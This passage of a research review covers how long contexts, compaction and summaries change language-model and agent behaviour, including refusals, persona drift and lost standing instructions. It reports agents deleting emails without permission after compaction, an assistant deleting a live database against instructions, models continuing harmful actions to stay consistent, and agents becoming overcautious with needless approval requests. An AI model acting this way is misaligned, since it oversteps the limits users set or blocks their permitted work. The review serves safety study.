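Geng and colleagues also tested whether statements about the survey topics caused the shifts. They replaced the most relevant sentences in the texts with a placeholder and found no consistent reduction in the shifts. On ten selected topics, Grok 4's shift after reading conservative texts was 90.0%, both with the full texts and with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information in it. However, the 50 most relevant sentences alone also produced a 90.0% shift, so specific passages may be enough too. A political book's outlook is still clear without those sentences, so the masked text remains relevant in a way that pseudo-words are not.

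### Assigned characters in long dialogues

A model should keep following a standing instruction however long the conversation becomes. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with personas, which are characters that the system prompt tells a model to play. The eight personas were fictional, such as the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, but the question also matters in practice. A school might tell a model to act as a tutor who asks questions instead of giving answers, and the lesson fails if the model stops doing this halfway through.

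Each of seven models first held dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The researchers then cut each dialogue at ten points, from no history to all of it, and put the same test questions after each part:

response = f(p, hₖ, x)

Here p is the persona instruction, hₖ is the first k rounds of the dialogue, and x is the test question. Only hₖ changes. In some dialogues, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In others, the user asked for ordinary things, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The baseline runs used the same dialogues without a persona.

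The models played their characters less faithfully as the dialogues grew, although every dialogue fitted within the context window. The decline was statistically significant from round 7 with ordinary requests, but only in the final rounds of interviews. The models drifted back towards their default behaviour, and by the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished persona replies from baseline replies had fallen by 41%. Larger models stayed in character better but also drifted.

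The effect on instruction following is less certain. At first, models with a persona did worse than the baseline on general instructions. They caught up during the interviews, but in conversations made up of ordinary requests their scores rose and then fell. However, the judge model that graded these answers agreed with a human grader only slightly more often than chance, partly because the two answers being compared were often equally good. IFBench tests precise instructions that a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Most changes on that test were not statistically significant.

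The results on refusals are more reliable, since the judge matched the human grader on 98% of a sample of 50. Models with a persona were at first more willing than the baseline to answer unsafe requests, but they refused more of them as the dialogue went on. Refusals of harmless requests rose over the course of interviews but fell in dialogues made up of ordinary requests. In one interview dialogue, Google's Gemma 3 27B played Mary Sibley, a character involved in witchcraft. It agreed to help stage a massacre for a television show when the request came with no earlier dialogue, but refused after 102 rounds.

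In this experiment, the same drift made the models follow their persona instruction less and refuse unsafe requests more often. Part of the safety gain came from losing a persona that had made the models less safe, and refusals by agents need separate tests, so the result doesn't show that long contexts generally make models safer.

### One changed fact

Invariance tests need a counterpart in which the history should change the answer. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) provides one, with 195 everyday conversations in text and photographs where something from an earlier turn makes a later, ordinary request dangerous. In one, a cutting board has held raw chicken, and the user later wants to cut tomatoes for a cold dish on the same board, which now looks empty. Models handled between 2.9% (the small Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct) and 92.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the conversations safely.

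A model might give the same warning to anyone who mentions a cutting board, so a safe reply doesn't prove that the earlier fact caused it. Deng and colleagues therefore made two versions of each of 60 conversations by editing one earlier user message, so that the risk was present in one version and cleared in the other. The final request, the images and the earlier replies stayed the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. Four models answered each version three times. The table shows how often they supported the user's plan.

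| Model | Risk present (%) | Risk cleared (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2 | 85.0 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7 | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2 | 84.4 | 72.2 |

The model should change its decision here. A model that ignored the edited message would have the same rate in both columns, whether it always approved the plan or always objected. The large differences show that all four models used the changed fact. When a model intervened in the risky version, it supported the plan in 70–83% of the matching safe versions.

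The values in both columns matter as well as the difference between them. Kimi-K3 had the largest difference but supported a dangerous plan almost four times as often as Claude. Claude was safer but supported only 73.3% of the plans whose risk had been cleared. Some of its other replies may have been requests for clarification rather than needless objections. Claude also judged all four models and could have favoured its own replies. On the main benchmark, its safety verdicts matched human checks in 89.7% of 300 conversations.

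A third version with an irrelevant edit would complete the test. If the user mentioned a different vehicle colour instead of a different height, a good model would give the same advice.

Deng and colleagues also tried putting all the user's messages into a single request, which had nearly restored full performance in Laban and colleagues' experiment. In DailySafe, it did not help consistently. Seven of the 16 models improved and nine got worse, and the average safety rate fell from 57.4% to 56.2%. This is possibly because each DailySafe turn already contains a request the model can act on, so it has less need to guess at missing requirements. A summary used to restart a conversation also needs to include facts like the vehicle's height, since the new chat has no other record of the risk.

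### What simulated histories can show

Simulated users are simpler than real ones, so it is uncertain whether the results understate or overstate the problem. Laban and colleagues believe the results understate it, because their simulated user always supplies everything the task requires, while a person may leave something out or change their mind. But real users can also help more than the simulated one, for instance by giving most of the details at once or by correcting a wrong assumption as soon as they see it. Laban and colleagues' manual check suggests that the simulator's mistakes matter little, since they put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of conversations.

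The dialogues in the persona study are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so the results from the last rounds come from an extreme case. The decline from round 7 and the losses with two-message instructions are more relevant to everyday use.

Researchers also have to choose between natural histories and controlled ones. In Laban and colleagues' simulations, each reply influences what the user says next, so two runs of the same task soon have different histories. These simulations show how errors build up, but make it hard to identify which turn caused a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues fixed everything except one message, so they could attribute the change in decisions to that message. However, their method requires a model to continue from replies it may not have written.

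*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, found that models can sometimes tell that earlier replies were not their own. This weakens tests that insert replies into the conversation history. A paired design offers some protection, because both versions contain the same inserted replies and detecting them should affect both. In half of Deng and colleagues' pairs, the inserted replies were only neutral acknowledgements, and clearing the risk still raised the rate of support by 57 to 66 points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues largely avoided the problem by having each model write its own side of the dialogue before the test.

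## Tests of agents on long tasks

An agent that works alone writes most of its own context, apart from the initial instructions and the results its tools return, whereas in a conversation the user supplies a large share. If the agent misreads a file name or misunderstands the user's aim early on, that mistake stays in the context for later steps. Some of its actions are also irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

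### How small risks add up

Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that irrelevant context changes an agent's decision in a harmful way. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful change in n steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 40% for 50 steps and 87% for 200.

Steps in a real task are not independent, so the true figure may be lower or higher. It is lower if the risk is concentrated in a few tasks, as a minority of questions accounted for most of the instability in the pseudo-word experiments. If one task in ten carries a 10% risk per step and the others carry none, the average is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of 50-step tasks will include a harmful change. The figure is higher if the risk grows during the task, perhaps because the context gets longer or small early mistakes mislead the agent later. If the risk rises steadily from 1% to 3% over 50 steps,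 the chance of at least one harmful change is about 64%.

The same caution applies to systems of several agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) notes that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong figure for the whole system. Evaluators therefore have to test whole tasks as well as single steps.

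### Reliability has lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on whole tasks. They divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on every run? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
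| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination between successes and failures, Brier score (which combines the two) |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, and also tested the agents with reworded instructions, altered data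 formats and tools that failed at random.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Progress was uneven across the dimensions. Newer models' confidence matched their results better, and they broke fewer rules as agents. Outcome consistency remained low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many were sensitive to reworded instructions.

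The robustness scores provide little evidence about prefix invariance. Each is a ratio of average accuracies, capped at 1:

robustness = min( accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1 )

As with net change, flips in opposite directions cancel out in this ratio, so an agent can score a perfect 1 even when many results have changed. None of the three robustness tests adds irrelevant history, so an agent could score well on all of them and still make mistakes because of an unrelated job earlier in the same session. The researchers could test this by adding such a history as a fourth condition, running each task several times with it, and comparing success rates task by task.

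### Task success and refusals in longer contexts

*When Refusals Fail* describes an experiment in which researchers did add irrelevant text, up to 200,000 tokens of it, to tasks from AgentHarm. These tasks require an agent to use several simulated tools, such as a search engine. Some are harmful and the agent should refuse them, while others are harmless. To keep difficulty from affecting the results, the researchers chose the easiest versions, which include step-by-step instructions. The table shows the results as they added more random tokens after the task description.

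| Model | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Fell from about 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell by about 10 points | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's maximum length |
| GPT-5 | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens | Stayed very high |

The paper's abstract gives a final refusal rate of about 10% for Grok 4 Fast, but the main text describes the rate as halving, so the size of the fall is unclear.

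A change in an agent's refusal rate does not by itself show whether the agent has become safer. On long prompts, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often but also failed more harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but this does not show that it did more harm, because it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Still, the results show that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold for long ones. A small share of refusals also came only after the agent had started work, when it might already have gathered information or used a tool.

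The type of padding also affected GPT-4.1-nano, which did best with passages of fiction and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Similarly, in the pseudo-word study, earlier questions and answers caused the highest INS. Both models tested with padding in each position did better when it came before the task than when it came after. The results in the table therefore come from a harsher test than an irrelevant prefix, because the padding separates the agent's instructions from its first action. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

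### Histories that contain harmful actions

An agent's history can also contain bad decisions, made by the agent or by another model that worked on the task earlier. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether models continue a harmful course of action. Each of its 100 short scenarios, set in fields such as healthcare and finance, gives a history of three harmful steps, and the model chooses the next action from four options. Two options are safe, such as stopping and notifying someone, and two are unsafe. The study covered 17 models, with reasoning switched off where possible.

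With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When also instructed to stay consistent with the history, they chose one in 91–98% of scenarios. The instruction had much less effect on smaller models from the same companies, with Claude Haiku 4.5 choosing unsafe actions in 14% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 nano in 7%. Even without the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose unsafe actions in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%, though Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order.

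After a history of only safe steps, the extra instruction produced unsafe choices in at most 8% of scenarios for any model, so the high rates came from combining the instruction with a harmful history. That combination created a conflict between obeying the developer and avoiding harm, and the leading models usually obeyed. This is not a failure of prefix invariance, because the instruction makes the history relevant. A developer could plausibly ask for consistency without knowing that an earlier step had been harmful. However, each scenario is a single multiple-choice decision with no real tools, so an agent that reasons before acting might behave differently.

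### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction creates a different problem, because information that should influence the agent can disappear. Write h for the full history, C(h) for the summary that replaces it, and a for the agent's next action. Good compaction would satisfy

D( P(a | h), P(a | C(h)) ) ≤ ε

This has the same form as behavioural prefix invariance, except that both contexts should contain the same relevant information. A summary that omits a standing instruction lacks some of that information.

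Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an email inbox. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied prefill awareness.) They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. After about 100,000 tokens, the system compacted the history, and the user sent a message that did not authorise deletions, such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. When the user repeated the instruction to wait right after compaction, it did so in 13 sessions.

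Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Unauthorised deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%).

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a similar test on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. An agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, does some ordinary work, and then gets a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's action. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule acted against it 47% of the time, so compaction removed much of the rules' effect but not all of it.

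Chen gave GLM-5.1 three versions of the history to separate the effect of a missing rule from that of a long context. The model never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted the rule, and the rate returned to 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the percentage of runs that broke a rule, with 15 runs per combination.

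| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen concludes that the model writing the summary causes the failure, not the one that acts. The low rates in the GLM row support the claim that the summarizing model is a cause. But with DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so the acting model matters too.

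The size of the effect also depends on the kind of rule and the length of the summary. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as destroying a live database. Chen's main tests used very short summaries. In a separate comparison, summaries of up to 300 words kept 88% of the rules, and the violation rate was 7%. Summaries of up to 15 words kept 23%, and the rate was 28%.

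### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues measured how well instructions survive compaction on a larger scale, adding 15 kinds of instruction to conversations and agent histories of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tested kept an average of 17% of the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini alone kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Compacting earlier preserved more instructions, and retention reached about 90% in one type of agent session when histories were only 10,000 tokens long.

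Artificially added instructions might be easier to lose, since a summariser could reasonably treat them as unimportant to the rest of the text. The researchers therefore also tested 126 instructions that software developers had written in real bug reports and feature requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate in real coding sessions. Summaries kept 81% of the 269 instructions users gave in 44 sessions. However, they lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of requests for features. The agent can often reconstruct a requested feature from the code it has already written, but an instruction not to touch a certain file may exist only in the conversation.

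The same team tested agents that had to recreate existing programs under three rules. The agents could not copy the original program, use the internet or build on the original code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Each summary is based on the one before it, so a lost rule is unlikely to return. The average number of missing rules per summary was 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In these runs, agents that broke the rules started before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why they started.

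Summaries can also add rules that have no basis in the history. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found that two open models invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. An invented permission is potentially more dangerous because the agent may take it as approval from the user. The evidence that invented restrictions change later actions is weak. The planned test found no significant effect, and a follow-up found one that Chu calls fragile. In one set of tasks, invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries when the system prompt explained where approval requirements come from, instead of stating vaguely that some actions need approval.

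The simplest way to protect an instruction is to keep it out of the text being summarised. In Chen's tests, compaction had no effect on rules in a system message that the software preserved. Adding the rules back after every compaction also reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens. This works only if someone has identified the rules in advance. Wang and colleagues automated that step with a small model that reads each user message and keeps a separate list of standing instructions. Their method preserved more than 90% of those instructions.

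### Full history, summaries and restarts

Compaction can also make an agent worse at its task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared several ways of handling the agent's history on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They ran every task twice. The table shows the average success rate and, in brackets, the percentage of tasks solved both times.

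| Context | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7 (77.4) | 82.7 (73.8) |
| Oldest text dropped | 63.7 (53.0) | 58.3 (47.0) |
| Summary, best existing prompt | 71.4 (59.5) | 46.1 (33.3) |
| Summary, tuned prompt | 77.1 (67.3) | 84.5 (79.2) |

For Kimi, dropping the oldest text worked better than any of the existing summary prompts. One likely reason is that agents in AppWorld can look up lost information again, and truncation leaves the latest steps intact.

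The team tuned the summary prompt in three steps:

1. At a point where compaction occurs, run the agent from the same state with the uncompressed recent history and with each of several candidate summaries.
2. Count how many more blocked or repeated actions each summary causes.
3. Show MiniMax-M3 the best and worst summaries from 12 such points, and have it rewrite the prompt.

MiniMax-M3 was also the agent and the summariser during tuning, but the tuned prompt helped Kimi more. Kimi scored slightly higher with the tuned prompt than with the full history, though a gap of 1.8 points on 168 tasks could easily be chance.

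Min and colleagues also measured how far the agent's choice of next action moved from its choice with the full history. They used total variation, one possible choice for D in the formula above, and corrected for noise. The distance was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary followed by the recent steps word for word, 0.233 when a new summary covered those steps, and 0.289 when the recent steps were missing. The new summary preserved less than half of the benefit of keeping the recent steps in full. These experiments used a window of only about 4,000 tokens, so agents with ordinary windows would compact far less often.

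A summary can also reverse a decision. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B was trying to fix the formatting of text copied from a terminal. The agent had chosen a method but had not yet implemented it when its context filled up. They restarted the session from that point many times, changing only how the history was handled. The agent kept to its chosen method in all 15 runs with the full history, but in only 13 of 35 with the software's default summary. In 26 of those 35 summaries, the model stated flatly that the method was impossible, although the agent had already worked out that it was possible. Some agents then treated this false conclusion as something they had checked themselves.

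Woolford and Suzuki's own compaction method did better, succeeding in 24 of 35 runs. It keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, but removes tool results and private reasoning, which the agent can look up if needed. On the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, a version of this method without access to earlier reasoning succeeded in 14 of 20 runs, while the default summary succeeded in none. The researchers have an interest in their own method, but they registered their tests in advance and used scorers who did not know which method each run used. They chose this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the results show how compaction can lose a decision but do not measure how often it does.

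On longer and more realistic tasks, compaction had less effect on scores. Salle and colleagues triggered it after 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive. On a benchmark for reproducing research papers, it scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came after 260,000 tokens or more. The researchers say the scores stayed stable because the goals never changed and the agents' progress was saved in files. Losing part of the conversation therefore did little harm to the work, even though rules were disappearing from the summaries.

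A restart removes more than compaction does, since a fresh agent gets only the original instructions and the saved files. Its benefits are less certain because these experiments did not compare a restart with a summary. It would restore the original rules exactly and remove any misleading conclusions or harmful precedents from the context. But the agent would lose later instructions and any decisions it had not saved, such as the chosen method in Woolford and Suzuki's session. Laban and colleagues advise starting a new chat with all the requirements in one message. Similarly, a user could reduce the loss by adding later instructions to the original ones before the restart and having the agent record its decisions, with reasons, in a file.

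## Evidence from deployed systems and what developers disclose

Companies that run chatbots and agents have records of real use that experimenters can only imitate, such as conversations that users resume after a week and agent sessions that last for days. Real use can also reveal faults in the software around the model that tests of the model alone would miss.

However, these records seldom show what caused a failure, because a user normally sends a request once, after one history. If a model fails at message 200, nobody knows how it would have answered the same request in a fresh chat. Comparing long conversations with short ones doesn't solve this, since people may use them for different things. For example, a safeguard might fail in 1% of short conversations and 3% of long ones. If risky requests are three times as common in long conversations, the history may have had no effect. A company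 could measure the history's effect by rerunning real requests many times, with and without their histories.

### Safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

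OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem exists, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. OpenAI gave no failure rate and no length at which failures begin, so the statement doesn't show how common the problem is.

Either of two faults could also explain the example. A long history might lead the model to grant a request that it would refuse in a fresh chat, which is a failure of behavioural prefix invariance to the extent that the history is irrelevant. Or the model might lose track of the user's earlier disclosure, which is highly relevant and should make it more careful. A fresh chat would not help in that case, since it would not contain the disclosure either.

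OpenAI's later changes address both faults. It first planned to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In October 2025, it announced that it had updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI put the new model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%, which could still mean a failure in almost one of every 20 test cases.

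A further update in May 2026 dealt with risks that become clear only gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to use earlier warning signs when interpreting a later request. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry such signs into later conversations for a limited time. The table shows the reported improvement in the rate of safe responses on difficult internal tests.

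| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of unsafe responses.

The company also checked whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. This resembles pairing a directional test with an invariance test, although individual answers can change without affecting overall preferences. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false statement in a summary could make the model needlessly cautious in a later conversation, much as an invented restriction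 in an agent's summary could.

An outside test supports the claim of progress. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had given it anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, so most were probably much shorter than the ones OpenAI had warned about.

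OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related weakness in agents. When staff tried out a model designed to work for long periods, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training for better recall of instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The company gives no figures and doesn't specify whether the forgotten instructions were still in the context.

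### Short requests on long-context servers

A long context window can affect users who never fill it. In August 2025, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent some short requests to servers the company was preparing for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a one-million-token window. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, this made the responses worse.

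The error began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who used the model through other companies' cloud services were much less affected. On Amazon's service, the share peaked at 0.18%.

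The average share of misrouted requests is a poor measure of how the harm was spread across users, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 messages each and the system misroutes 0.8% of them, or 400 messages. If it routes every message independently, about a third of the users get at least one bad response, and hardly anyone gets more than two. If the routing is completely sticky, eight users get 50 bad responses each and the rest get none.

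Sticky routing could also make a server fault look like a problem with the conversation's history. A user whose answers had become worse might start a new chat, reach a different server and get better answers, then wrongly blame the text of the old conversation.

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that the company investigated, and it found this error and two unrelated ones. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

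Another of the errors, in the software that selects the next token, appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. This is a more serious version of the batch effects that can confound an outside test of prefix invariance.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout on its own platforms by 16 September. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. The case shows that a model's test scores may not apply to every server that runs it. It doesn't prove that supporting long inputs necessarily worsens responses to short ones, because the company did not explain why the long-context servers produced worse responses.

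### Missing history and ignored history

When a chatbot stops following an early instruction, the model may have failed to follow it even though it was in the context, or the product may have removed it before the model ran. The user sees the same result either way, but a model that uses its context better would fix only the first problem.

Anthropic confirmed a case of missing history in April 2026. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history so that the model can see why it made each change. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it on every turn for the rest of the session. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning available, so users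 saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The update had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

In the same month, Anthropic caused a different problem by adding an instruction to Claude's system prompt. To make Claude less wordy, the instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider range of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time to measure their effects, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

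The instruction was meant to change the model's behaviour, so it was not irrelevant context, but it was meant to shorten text, not to make the code worse. In this case Anthropic compared the same models with and without part of the prefix, but its accounts of these faults include no similar comparison for conversation history.

The evidence about Google's Gemini is weaker because it comes from users' claims, not controlled tests. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reports complaints that the chat app does not provide the advertised window of up to one million tokens on the Pro and Ultra plans. One user claimed that the app accepted a huge file at first but then retained only about 16,000 tokens of conversation, or 25 to 30 messages. Others reported that AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, offered the full window. If so, the app was probably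 trimming the history. Google had not replied when the article appeared in June 2026.

A tester could separate the two causes by sending the entire conversation through a developer interface several times and comparing the results with the app's. If the model follows the early instruction there but not in the app, the app has probably removed or shortened the text. Asking the chatbot to repeat the instruction is a weaker check. An exact repetition shows that the instruction is still available to the model, but a failure could have either cause.

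Some trade-press articles also confuse the two. In *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, a consultant's guest article on the news site VentureBeat, Anand (2026) asks readers to imagine an agent that has lost its rules by the third day of a job. Anand attributes the loss both to rules being pushed out of memory and to attention spreading thinly over a long text. The article gives no data or named cases, so it isn't evidence that such losses have happened in real companies. The compaction experiments are much better evidence that they can happen.

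Anand's remedy is still sensible. Ordinary software outside the model would check each proposed action against fixed rules and block any that broke them. This would work whether the model had lost a rule or ignored it, but only for rules precise enough for a program to check. It could block an email to an outside address, for example, but could not easily judge whether the email was misleading.

### Long inputs in system cards

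Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and safety tests. Recent cards cover conversations with several turns, but even a conversation with many turns can be short. Twenty messages of 100 tokens make a context of only 2,000 tokens, while developers publish long-context scores for inputs of up to a million tokens.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests on self-harm and violence in which the model must infer harmful intent from the whole conversation, because typically no single message reveals it. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models. These tests are valuable because they require the model to use earlier messages, but they don't show whether a long stretch of irrelevant text would make it miss the same signs.

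OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks from difficult examples based on real use, including cases that earlier models had handled badly. It reports the rate of safe responses for each category of risk and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The scores are therefore suitable for comparing models but not for estimating how often users encounter failures. They don't show which conversations fail, or whether the same ones fail on every run. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards in its products, so the model may perform differently in ChatGPT.

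In one test in the card, an automated attacker converses with the model, adapts to its answers, and tries to obtain harmful help. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This standard is stricter than an average. Small risks add up over attempts, as they do over an agent's steps, so a model with a high average can still do badly. Shi and colleagues applied a similarly strict standard to irrelevant sentences, and a tester could extend it to long irrelevant histories, with repeated runs to allow for chance.

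OpenAI also states that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol over longer sequences of steps. But it reports the jailbreak test results by number of attempts, not by context length. The card's chapter on hallucinations covers only cases that users had flagged.

Anthropic also separates ability from safety in its cards. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists long context among the capabilities tested. Its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 summarises safety results separately for single messages and conversations. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. Single-message scores therefore can't replace tests of conversations, and neither kind of test necessarily involves long inputs.

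*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, has headings on harmlessness, agent safety and honesty but none on long inputs. This is only weak evidence about the card itself, because the review concentrates on what is new.

Developer guides sometimes warn about problems with long tasks. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers on agents that grow more and more cautious, until they ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. It also warns that the model sometimes stops before finishing a long task, more often at low and medium reasoning effort. The guide gives no rates for either problem.

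According to the same guide, a developer's request to continue a conversation with this model can include the model's earlier reasoning, but Anthropic's system may reject such a request if the system prompt, the tool descriptions or an earlier message has changed. An outside tester who wants to change one fact in a conversation's history, as Deng and colleagues did, may therefore have to leave out the stored reasoning or start a new conversation. Anthropic is better placed to run this kind of test.

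Developers could make their disclosures more useful without publishing private conversations or dangerous prompts. They could report safety and honesty scores at several input lengths, along with INS, WTD and the noise floor for the same requests with and without irrelevant history. They could also publish the success rate for each request with and without that history, identifying the request only by a number. The certificate that Kim and colleagues propose would not provide this information, because it covers only the strict sense of prefix invariance.

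### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems.

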